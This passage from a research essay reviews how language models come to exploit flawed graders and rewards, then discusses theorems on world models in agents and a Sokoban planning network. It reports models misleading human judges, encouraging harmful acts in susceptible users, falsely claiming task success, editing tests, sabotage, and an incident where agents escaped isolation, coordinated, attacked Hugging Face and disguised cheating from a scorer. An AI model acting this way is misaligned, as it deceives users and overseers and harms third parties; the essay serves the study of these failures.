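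The most serious objection to Demski's argument concerns networks that contain a planner. Wei Dai suggested that supervised training might produce a network with a goal of its own, such as minimising the number stored as its "loss". Such a network would answer questions well until it understood enough about its computer to overwrite the number. Another commenter thought this unlikely because training should favour goals that are simple to state in terms of the network's inputs, just as evolution gave animals an aversion to pain rather than a desire to spread their DNA. Dai answered that the simpler goals would not score as well given enough training on sufficiently varied data.

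Demski accepts that his argument does not rule out such a planner. If one coherent part of the network both manipulates the data and benefits from the result, simpler parts may lack the information needed to share the benefit, and the parasites that normally remove manipulation would have little effect. The experiments by Krueger and colleagues can't settle this, because a policy consisting of one number is too simple to contain a planner.

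## Language models trained on ratings and automatic graders

A large language model may be complex enough to contain a planner. Before reward training, it has learned to predict a vast amount of text, including text about exams, customer ratings and software tests. If it then exploits a flaw in its grader, it may have done so through planning, and selection might seem to explain very little of the behaviour.

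However, the reward update uses no more information than it did in the hidden-button example. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second network, called a reward model, to imitate those ratings, and adjust the language model to score well with the reward model. For programming and mathematics, an automatic grader often replaces the reward model. In either case, an exploit can become common because reward strengthened something the model happened to do, or because the model found the exploit by reasoning.

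### Wrong answers that convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's mistakes more convincing. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of similar size wrote programs. The researchers gave 35 people three minutes to judge each argument and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program. The judges could consult the passage or run their own tests, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

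Training barely changed how often the models were right, but judges approved their answers more often. The last two columns below cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
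| Questions, reward model built from general chat ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, even incorrect programs often passed all the tests that judges wrote for them. The training reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because people in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 tests per program on average and avoided complicated inputs. A model trained this way will write programs that handle easy inputs, and these will pass most of the tests that a hurried person writes, even if the model doesn't represent the person. This explanation is simpler than Wen and colleagues' suggestion that the model may have learned to predict and exploit the judges' tests.

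The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests. Training can't have favoured unreadable code for its effect on readers, because nobody read the code during training and the reward depended only on whether it passed two tests. The unreadability may have been a by-product of whatever helped programs pass, or it may have arisen through drift.

The researchers also used a probe to try to detect wrong programs from the model's activations. The probe worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on this one. The model may not have represented its programs as wrong, or it may have represented this in a form that the probe missed.

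Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The figures in the table are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. They may still describe what happens when a reward has large gaps, and Wen and colleagues found that models trained on true correctness misled people far less.

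### Two users in a hundred

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with a different source of reward. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, on approval from users simulated by other language models. In each round, they collected conversations and trained the model to produce more like those the users rated especially well and fewer like those they rated especially badly.

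The starting model had already been through safety training and, with few exceptions, behaved well. The method could find exploits only through random variation in the model's replies, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. In a therapy setting, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement. In a booking setting, it learned to claim success when an error had prevented the booking. Williams and colleagues think that small changes to harmless replies were enough to raise approval. Training could then have strengthened the behaviour gradually, as probably happened with the twitching swimmers in Sims's simulator.

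They then reduced the share of therapy users who would reward harmful encouragement to 2%. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and behaved normally with the rest. A hypothetical calculation shows why training favours this. Suppose encouragement raises the chance of approval by 50 percentage points among susceptible users and lowers it by 50 points among the others. Encouraging everyone changes average approval by 0.02 × 50 − 0.98 × 50, or −48 points. Encouraging only the susceptible users raises it by 1 point. The gain is small, but the other users' ratings don't offset it as long as the model can tell the two groups apart.

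The model needs a cue to tell which users are susceptible. Each user had a short background, and the susceptible users' backgrounds included traits that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. A model that understood people could have reasoned from these traits that the users would be easy to manipulate. But the result held even when the backgrounds did not describe these users as gullible, so the exact cue was unimportant. Like Ofria's digital organisms, which recognised their test inputs, the model had to represent a difference but not why it mattered.

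The booking example allows a similar explanation. Claiming success avoided bad ratings only because the user could not see that the booking had failed. The model could learn that reporting errors leads to bad ratings without representing what the user could see. When the researchers used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the false claims stopped, but the model began to talk users out of booking. This also avoided bad ratings, and the filter was less likely to catch it.

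The users were all simulated, and Williams and colleagues accept that some of their feedback is unrealistic. They argue that the 2% result makes this less important, because a few real users who rate this way would be enough to produce the effect. The effect also appeared in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same on standard tests of flattery and toxicity as it had before training, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the change.

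### How often the exploit appears before training

In the hidden-button example, training could not strengthen tapping until the learner had tapped. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies how this condition applies to language models. The task is an arithmetic puzzle, such as making 24 from 2, 3 and 4. The model receives one file containing the puzzle and another that checks the answer, and it can edit both. The training reward depends on whether the check passes. A separate calculation, not used in training, determines whether the model solved the original puzzle.

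The researchers trained eight existing chat and coding models on this reward. Only two learned to cheat, while the other six got better at arithmetic, although the same loophole was open to all of them. Each model had presumably read a great deal of code, so general knowledge of how tests work was evidently not enough to make them cheat.

Khalifa and colleagues then trained the models that had not cheated to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer. They kept every solution that passed the check, as developers commonly do, so fewer than 200 of the examples (about 1.2%) were cheats. The models still almost never cheated after this imitation training. During the reward training that followed, however, cheating peaked at 80 to 90% of attempts in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. It stayed below 20% in two smaller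 models, and Llama-3.1-8B never learned to cheat.

A further experiment kept the number of imitation examples at 2,000 and varied the share of cheats. Models trained with 5% cheats started cheating later than those trained with 10 or 20%. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the smaller models that had mostly not cheated before, reached a cheating rate of about 80% with each of these shares. This is strong evidence that the examples of cheating caused the later cheating, since the amount of data and training was the same each time.

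The examples also seem to have affected how the models cheated. A model that learned from reward alone always changed the puzzle to fit an answer it could compute, while one that had first imitated o4-mini almost always changed the check instead. This difference fits selection, because reward strengthens whichever variant a model already produces. It would be harder to explain if both models had understood the loophole and chosen the best way to use it.

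Other models may start with a higher rate. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the tasks 0.6% of the time and a related model with more reinforcement learning did so 13.9% of the time. The survey calls this comparison suggestive and warns against pooling such rates, because they depend heavily on the task. If the learner at the desk had started by tapping 0.6% of the time, it would have needed about 880 updates to reach 50%, so training can act on a rate that looks negligible in testing.

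*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* reports that advanced models, without any training on the task, got high visible scores on safety gridworlds while doing badly on the hidden objective, and that further reinforcement learning did not correct this. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy immediately, and they settled on it before trying the safe one.

A language model can also learn from experience without changing its parameters. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play a series of text games with access to a record of their earlier games. Three of the five models exploited a planted flaw, often only after several wins and losses, and a model that had exploited it once was much more likely to do so again. These models resemble the learning planner at the desk more than the reward-trained learner. The repetition is not conclusive evidence of learning,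 because some runs may have been more prone to exploitation from the start.

### From a mistaken exploit to a deliberate one

The same exploit can begin as a mistake and later become deliberate. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) give an example from a 14-billion-parameter coding model they trained with a grader that had known flaws. At step 20, the model sorted a list correctly. At step 40, it submitted code that passed the grader's comparison without sorting anything, and its written reasoning treated this as a valid solution. At step 80, it was unsure. By step 140, it wrote that the code was "not solving the problem" but that the tests would accept it, and submitted it anyway.

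At step 40, reward strengthened an exploit that the model, judging by what it wrote, did not recognise as one. By step 140, the model explicitly described the gap between the task and the grader while behaving the same way. Someone who saw only the submitted code could not have told these stages apart.

Because that is only one example, Beigi and colleagues also measured the model's knowledge throughout training. They showed it a task and a program and asked whether the program was correct, whether the grader would accept it and what flaw might explain the difference. Two other language models scored its answers. Its scores rose first for judging correctness, then for predicting the grader's verdict, then for reasoning about exploits, and all three rose before cheating became frequent. By the end of training, the model's programs passed an average of 86% of the flawed grader's tests but only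 12% of the complete set, where the average had peaked at 49%.

This order counts against the idea that frequent exploitation always comes before understanding. But the measurements have a weakness, because asking a model what flaw might explain a program's success prompts it to look for one. A good answer may therefore show that the model can find the flaw when asked, rather than that it was already using this knowledge.

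Beigi and colleagues' experiments on the model's activations are more informative. The researchers found directions in the activations corresponding to the three kinds of knowledge, and removing these directions reduced cheating but left ordinary coding ability mostly intact. This suggests that the model used what the directions encode, but it doesn't establish exactly what they encode, because the researchers derived them from the model's answers to the same leading questions.

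The model also adapted when the grader changed. When the researchers blocked some flaws, it moved to others that still earned reward. When they switched to a reward for correct programs, cheating fell, but the model could still describe the flaws, and cheating quickly returned once the flawed reward came back. Training continued after each change in these reward-switching experiments, so the adaptation may be partly due to the training process. Still, the quick return of cheating suggests that honest behaviour on a repaired grader is poor evidence that the model has lost an exploit.

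According to Beigi and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that training models on coding tasks with exploitable tests led them, on unrelated tasks, to commit sabotage and pretend to comply with training. Khalifa and colleagues add that this work documented tampering with tests in the environments Anthropic uses to train its production models. Sabotage of unrelated work would be surprising if reward had strengthened only a fixed response to one test. Training must have changed something broader, but that could be a general willingness to cheat, without a detailed model of graders.

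*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether different background beliefs would stop reward exploitation from leading to broader misalignment. It first trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented exploiting a reward as compatible with good behaviour, and then rewarded it on coding problems whose tests were wrong. The documents did not prevent the model from becoming misaligned more generally. This suggests that changing what a model has read about exploits does not reliably change how being rewarded for them affects it.

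### Planning around a check that did not exist

The clearest recent case of explicit reasoning about a grader is an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer-security tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

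Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the required answer to any of the tasks, but they hardly used it. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. Much of their later work went into making cheating look legitimate, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Cotra told Axios that the agents kept coordinating after they had the answers (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

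OpenAI had not included the check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. They had added an arrow that did not exist, unlike the planner that recommended posts, whose diagram was missing one. Selection on the benchmark's actual score could not have produced their efforts to get around the check, because those efforts could not raise that score.

The agents' actions are better evidence of this belief about the scorer than their written reasoning alone, because the actions make little sense unless the belief was guiding them. Agents that had seen an answer called themselves "poisoned", and some warned newcomers not to look at it. Others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. In a shorter account under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, though some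 wanted solutions to particular tasks or access to shared resources.

Earlier reward training may still have shaped what the agents reasoned about. They worked hard to disguise their recorded actions but seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read their reasoning, which would have exposed the deception. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught the agents not to worry about this, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning. If so, the agents were planning around the scorer while also following a habit they had formed because past rewards left out their reasoning. Another possibility is that the agents got the idea that their reasoning wouldn't be checked from the ExploitGym paper.

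The investigation can't show how the agents' interest in scorers arose, because this was outside its agreed scope. The investigators also could not run the main model involved and relied on other AI systems to analyse most of the transcripts. Greenblatt notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. Rewards may have encouraged such behaviour before July, or the agents may have worked it out again each time. The Decoder reports that METR had already called for investigations of this kind to trace an agent's motives back to its training.

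### Silence and stated reasons

The OpenAI agents wrote long explanations, but other models exploit a grader without writing about it. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) separates explicit exploits, which a model describes in its reasoning, from implicit ones, where the reasoning looks like an ordinary solution. An implicit exploit could be a habit that the model doesn't recognise, or one that it recognises but leaves out of its reasoning. Beigi and colleagues found that direct questions revealed more knowledge than the model's reasoning did, so reasoning that doesn't mention a flaw is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

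Counts of how often models mention an exploit therefore give only a rough minimum. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined 681 runs in which two automated judges agreed that an agent had exploited one. In 404 runs (59%), the agent identified the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. In 291 of those 404 runs, it identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy. Another 225 runs contained only general remarks, such as comments about overfitting (fitting the quirks of the available data). Counting those remarks as awareness would raise the rate to 92%. Neither figure establishes what the agents represented, since an agent can describe a shortcut accurately without seeing anything wrong with it.

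A stated reason can mislead in the opposite direction. Williams and colleagues trained their model without written reasoning, and only afterwards asked it to reason before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's good, even when it had to misread the conversation to do so. They call this motivated reasoning. The harmful behaviour developed before the model wrote any of these reasons, so reward can't have originally strengthened the written reasons. In a few cases the model mentioned the traits that distinguished susceptible users, so it may have represented the real cue as well as giving a false justification.

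*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) points out that a reward for correct final answers is the same whether a model derived the answer or guessed it and then checked it. The paper conjectures that such rewards encourage guessing, because a guess is sometimes rewarded and giving up never is. These rewards could equally strengthen a habit of guessing or a considered decision to guess, so looking at the reward does not show which one a model has learned.

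The adaptation test would be more direct. Researchers could tell a trained model that they had repaired a flaw in the grader and see whether the model stopped trying to exploit that flaw. But the model might continue because it did not believe them, or stop because they had mentioned cheating. So they would need to vary the wording, include false reports of repairs, and combine the test with changes to the model's activations.

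## When success requires an internal model: theorems and a Sokoban network

An agent may be able to exploit a single grader or simulator without modelling it. But researchers have proved that an agent that succeeds in a wide enough range of situations must, in some sense, contain a model of its world, however it was trained. This is the strongest argument against expecting highly capable systems to exploit dependencies they do not represent. If this argument is right, such exploitation should be confined to narrow tasks, and general agents would mostly exploit dependencies they represent.

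### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does for a room. People often take the title to mean that good control requires an internal model.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains that Conant and Ashby's proof concerns a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible. Under several strong assumptions, such a regulator must give a fixed response to each state of the system instead of choosing at random. Conant and Ashby interpret this list of responses as a model of the system. But the list may contain the same response for every state, so the proof doesn't show that the regulator must distinguish between states. By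 this standard, a pump that keeps a cellar dry by running all the time would be a model of the rain, even though it does the same thing in all weather.

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) read the theorem as showing only that some optimal regulator of this kind exists. On that reading, an optimal regulator doesn't even need a fixed response to each state.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view to the one in Conant and Ashby's title. He argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a robot can keep sensing its surroundings and reacting to them without storing a description of them. Richens and colleagues accept that the success of agents trained without explicit models has largely supported Brooks, but they ask whether those agents have learned a model anyway.

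### Adapting to many changes

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that must keep making good decisions when its environment changes. They describe the task with a causal influence diagram that has one decision and one utility. A change is an intervention on the other variables, such as fixing one at a chosen value, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent learns which change has happened but can't retrain. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls below the best possible.

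If the agent decides optimally after every such change, its policy determines the whole causal model of the variables that affect its utility, both the arrows and the probabilities. If its regret is small but not zero, the policy determines an approximate model. That model's errors grow in proportion to the regret, and the weakest arrows may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after any of these changes.

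The proof recovers the model by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an inspector must keep or discard crates of fruit without opening them. Discarding a mouldy crate scores 1, discarding a good one scores −1 and keeping a crate scores 0, so the inspector should discard crates if more than half are mouldy. An observer wants to know p, the usual proportion of mouldy crates. The observer tells the inspector that someone has replaced a random fraction q of the crates with mouldy ones, which raises the proportion to

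q + (1 − q)p.

If the inspector starts discarding crates when q passes 0.375, p must be 0.2. The observer repeats the procedure, this time telling the inspector that someone has made the warehouse damp. If the inspector now switches at about 0.17, the proportion of mould in a damp warehouse is 0.4, so damp causes mould. With enough such questions, the observer can reconstruct the diagram, even though the inspector only answers "keep" or "discard".

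The theorem applies only if some change in the environment would alter the best decision. It also has rare exceptions, such as when a variable affects the spread of the results but not their average, and so never affects the best decision.

A more serious restriction is that the agent's decision must not affect the environment variables that determine its utility. The inspector's choice doesn't make the fruit mouldy, but a recommender's posts can change the opinions that determine later clicks, so the theorem doesn't cover the recommender. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, because the restriction mainly simplifies their proofs.

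### Achieving many goals

Richens and colleagues drop this restriction and consider an agent that acts on its world. The environment stays the same while the goals vary. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. Every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time. The agent can choose between at least two actions.

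A goal is a sequence of conditions to meet in order, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. Given a goal, the agent follows a policy with no randomness. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

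Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some other state. Richens and colleagues prove that one can calculate an estimate of P from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. The observer gives it a goal with two alternatives, that the door opens at most r times in ten pushes or that it opens more than r times. The robot's first move commits it to one alternative. When r is 2, the door has a 38% chance of opening at most twice, so the robot should bet on "more". When r is 3, the chance of at most three openings is 65%, so it should bet on "at most". The observer can infer from the robot's switch between 2 and 3 that the door opens on roughly 30% of pushes. With more pushes, the estimate becomes more precise.

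By the formula, an agent with a failure rate of 10% on goals of depth 100 must determine the door's probability to within about 0.07, and so must an agent with a failure rate of 90% on goals of depth 1,000. Even an agent that usually fails therefore needs an accurate model if its goals are long. Unlikely outcomes are an exception. If P is 0.001, the first agent's error can be nearly five times P, so it may know almost nothing about that outcome.

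Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on more data could achieve deeper goals, and their policies gave more accurate estimates. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The average error still fell in proportion to 1/√n, so good average performance was enough for the procedure to work in this small environment.

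They conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. In the terms used here, this claim is about what the finished policy contains. Model-free training may still produce an agent this general, but the agent's policy will then contain the information in a model.

### Agents that care only about the next step

The bound becomes useless when n is 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no useful bound exists in that case. They consider a myopic agent, whose every goal must be met immediately after its first action. Even if the agent is optimal for all of these goals, its policy puts no limit on any individual transition probability.

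The agent only needs to know which action is best. If the left button opens a door 90% of the time and the right button 80% of the time, the agent presses left. It would also press left if the figures were 2% and 1%. An observer who sees this choice learns that the left button is at least as good as the right, but each probability could still lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

The myopic agent must still get the ranking right, so the result doesn't mean that it can succeed while knowing nothing. But a ranking is exactly what reward can supply without a model, as it did for the learner with the hidden button.

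### Randomness and hidden states

The 2025 theorem covered only deterministic agents that can see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both conditions. Agents may choose at random, provided that their failure rate is below one half. The method requires this limit because an agent that tosses a coin between two incompatible alternatives always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, but an observer would learn nothing from its choices.

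Cifuentes points out that, oddly, the extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. With no deadline, an agent that wanders at random will eventually push the door the required number of times, so the only decision that takes any knowledge is the initial bet. The goals also refer to the true states of the world, so the agent may achieve one without being able to tell. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the hidden states. Cifuentes adds that the result might not hold if the agent were penalised for taking a long time.

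An agent that can't distinguish any states couldn't learn the right bet by watching the world. It could still learn the bet from reward, if the reward depended on the true state, because training would strengthen whichever bet was rewarded more often. The information the theorem guarantees might then get into the policy through selection alone.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also allows randomness and hidden states, but requires only low average regret over a set of tests. Each test is a bet on whether an event will follow a given series of actions. Suppose the event has an 80% chance. An agent that bets against it 10% of the time succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 instead of 0.8, a relative regret of 7.5%. An agent with low regret therefore rarely bets on the less likely outcome, except when the two outcomes are almost equally likely and the choice barely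 affects its chance of success.

The same reasoning shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose it reaches a junction that looks the same whether it came from the north or the south, but the event has an 80% chance in one case and 20% in the other. An agent that doesn't remember where it came from must bet the same way in both cases, and its regret averages 37.5%. An agent with lower regret must have some internal state that differs between the two histories.

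These bets show only whether the agent treats an event as more or less likely than not. Nayebi proves that even a perfect record of them may not determine the agent's probabilities. An observer can recover those probabilities by offering the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known odds, then finding the odds at which it switches, as with the inspector and the fruit.

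### How much a single optimal policy reveals

The theorems so far require success on many tasks or after many changes. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask what an observer can learn about an environment from a policy that is optimal for a single reward function. They assume that the policy is deterministic, has no memory and has access to the environment's state. The reward depends only on the state and is not the same in every state. The observer initially treats all sets of transition probabilities as equally likely.

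They prove that learning the optimal policy gives this observer exactly

n log₂ m

bits of information, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. With three states and two actions, for example, there are 2³ = 8 possible policies. Swapping what the two actions do in some state also swaps which of them the best policy should choose there. No policy can therefore be optimal in a larger share of environments than another, and each is best in one eighth of them. Learning which policy is best rules out the other seven eighths, which amounts to three bits.

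A policy can be optimal for one task while containing only a small part of a world model. For example, an environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, and an optimal policy for one reward gives about 46 bits of information about all of them combined.

The result also shows a weakness in using information as evidence of representation. A policy that takes the same action in every state, like the pump that never stops, gives the observer as many bits as any other policy, however elaborate, because knowing that it is optimal rules out just as many environments. The observer gets the information by combining the policy with the knowledge that it is optimal, and the policy need not have any internal state that corresponds to that information. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form an internal model takes.

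### Why a narrow exploit escapes the theorems

A single exploit in a fixed setting doesn't have to meet any of the demanding conditions. The evolved radio only had to work in one room. The learner at the desk had one goal and one decision, and a final choice between two actions can convey at most one bit. The post recommender was trained on a single score, with the same kind of user throughout.

Complex systems can also exploit dependencies they don't represent. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Suppose a language model trains on 10,000 different programming problems, and the grader accepts any program that ends with a particular command. Solving the problems honestly requires a lot of programming knowledge, but the same command earns full marks on all of them. Because the flaw never varies, the language model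 can score as well by habitually adding the command as it could by representing the grader in detail.

However, if each problem came with a different flawed grader and the model had to exploit each one at the first attempt, it would need some internal state that distinguished the flaws, much as the agent at the junction needs to remember where it came from. An agent can still perform well on average while ignoring a dependency that rarely matters. If the dependency matters on only one task in 1,000, ignoring it entirely adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the agent's average regret.

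If an agent finds new exploits in many unfamiliar settings without further training, the theorems therefore give good reason to think it has a model of what it is exploiting. They give much less reason to think so when an agent repeats one exploit many times, even if it has an excellent model of everything else.

### Models that are recoverable but perhaps not used

Another objection is that, even where the theorems apply, an observer may be able to calculate a model from an agent's behaviour without the agent ever using one. Imagine a table that lists the right first move for every goal in the sticky-door procedure. An observer could recover the door's probability from the table, but using the table only involves looking up a goal and reading off the move, without predicting anything.

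Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that it uses the model for planning or anything else. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, remarks that the meaning of "model" is still ambiguous and that even an ordinary policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model of the world.

The objection that a table would be impossibly large is convincing for very general agents, but not for every agent that the theorem covers. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so an agent that handled all of them would have to compress its answers, and a model is an obvious way to do that. But the proof uses only a small subset of the goals, which by Nayebi's count grows in proportion to the depth times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With depth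 50, 5 actions and 20 states, that comes to about 100,000 entries, which would easily fit on a memory card.

Richens and colleagues are mainly interested in a different consequence, which holds even when the policy is a lookup table. Whoever produces the policy must have obtained all the information in the model, by whatever means, so an agent can't become this capable in a world whose workings are too hard to learn. That is a reasonable claim about what general ability requires, but it doesn't show whether the agent uses the information when it acts.

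Nayebi's result about memory comes closer to doing so, because it concerns the internal state the policy uses to choose its bet. If the agent's regret is low enough, that state must differ between the two routes to the junction, and the difference must change what the agent does. The agent then represents which way it came, in the minimal sense that applied to Thompson's circuit and its two tones, though it may still not represent why the route matters.

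Researchers have to look inside the network to learn more. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal record of the board. When researchers altered that record, the network's predictions changed to match, even for positions outside its training data.

Richens and colleagues (2025) argue that requiring an agent to respond consistently to changes in its internal model comes close to assuming that it has a causal model, so the reasoning behind such experiments risks being circular. That objection applies if researchers assume the consistent response, but an experiment that measures it provides evidence because the network can fail the test.

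### Plans inside a Sokoban network

The best-studied network of this kind plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level impossible to solve. A good player therefore has to think ahead.

In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used standard model-free reinforcement learning to train a network with no built-in simulator or search procedure, so any ability to plan had to be learned. The network has several layers of memory cells arranged like the board, and it updates them several times before each move. The agents played well and did better with extra time to compute. This suggested that they were planning, but a large collection of rules of thumb might have produced the same behaviour.

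Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans themselves. They trained a network with three layers and three updates per move on 250 million steps of play. The levels had an eight-by-eight board with four boxes and four targets. They guessed that a planning network would keep two facts about each square:

- the direction from which the player will next step onto it, if at all
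- the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, if at all

To test this, they trained probes to predict both facts from the network's memory cells. The simplest probe for a square used only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square, and had 160 adjustable parameters. They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000. For comparison, they also trained probes on the board itself, and these could succeed only by computing the future moves themselves. The probes trained on the memory cells did far better. Adding the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network evidently stored each prediction at the matching position.

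Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive updates, some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, often several at the same time. In some levels, the network first drew a short route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the network stand still for five moves at the start of each of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra updates, its routes became steadily better predictions of what it later did.

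To check that the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues altered them. They designed levels with a short solution and a longer one, and the network normally chose the short one. They then added the pattern that a probe had learned for "never" to the network's memory at each square of the short route, and the pattern for the direction leading along the long route at that route's first square. They counted the intervention as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random patterns of similar size. They made 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

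| What the researchers redirected | Layer | Success with learned patterns | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Player's route | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Player's route | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box's route | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box's route | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns redirected the player in about 30% of levels, with standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points across patterns. Disturbing the short route in any way may sometimes be enough to make the network avoid it. The results for boxes in the third layer are more persuasive, because random patterns almost never worked and the learned ones usually did.

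The researchers marked only the first square of the long route, and the network had to find the rest and complete the level. In the examples they decoded, the internal plan had also switched to the long route. This suggests that the learned patterns did more than mark some squares as forbidden. It is good evidence that the network carries information about its future moves and uses it to choose the next one, so it represents those moves in the full sense needed here.

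The plans and the benefit of extra thinking time also developed together. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million steps for the first 50 million. They gave each copy five moves to think and counted how many more it solved of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels. The increase was larger for copies whose plans the probes could decode better. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studied a network of the same design and found that extra thinking time began to help within 70 million training steps. After that, the benefit grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned to solve most of the medium levels without it.

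*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reads the plans of such a network from individual channels of its memory, without training a probe. This makes it less likely that the probes computed the plans themselves.

None of the theorems strictly applies to this network, which has only one kind of goal. But its training resembled their conditions in one way, since the boxes, walls and targets were in different places in each level. A fixed sequence of moves would therefore have failed in almost every level. Repeating the same action does work when the task is to tap a hidden button that never moves.

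The network also handled some changes it had not encountered in training. Bush and colleagues give examples in which it formed plans for levels with extra boxes and revised its plans when walls appeared or disappeared during play. These changes were visible on the board and altered the layout but not the rules, so they don't show whether the network would adapt if boxes began to behave differently.

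Bush and colleagues consider the network to be planning, but their definition of planning doesn't require a separate model that can be used to answer arbitrary questions about the game. The network may be able to predict where its own plan will move a box, but not the result of every move it might make. The researchers found similar evidence in a different type of network playing Sokoban and in a network of the original design playing a version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.
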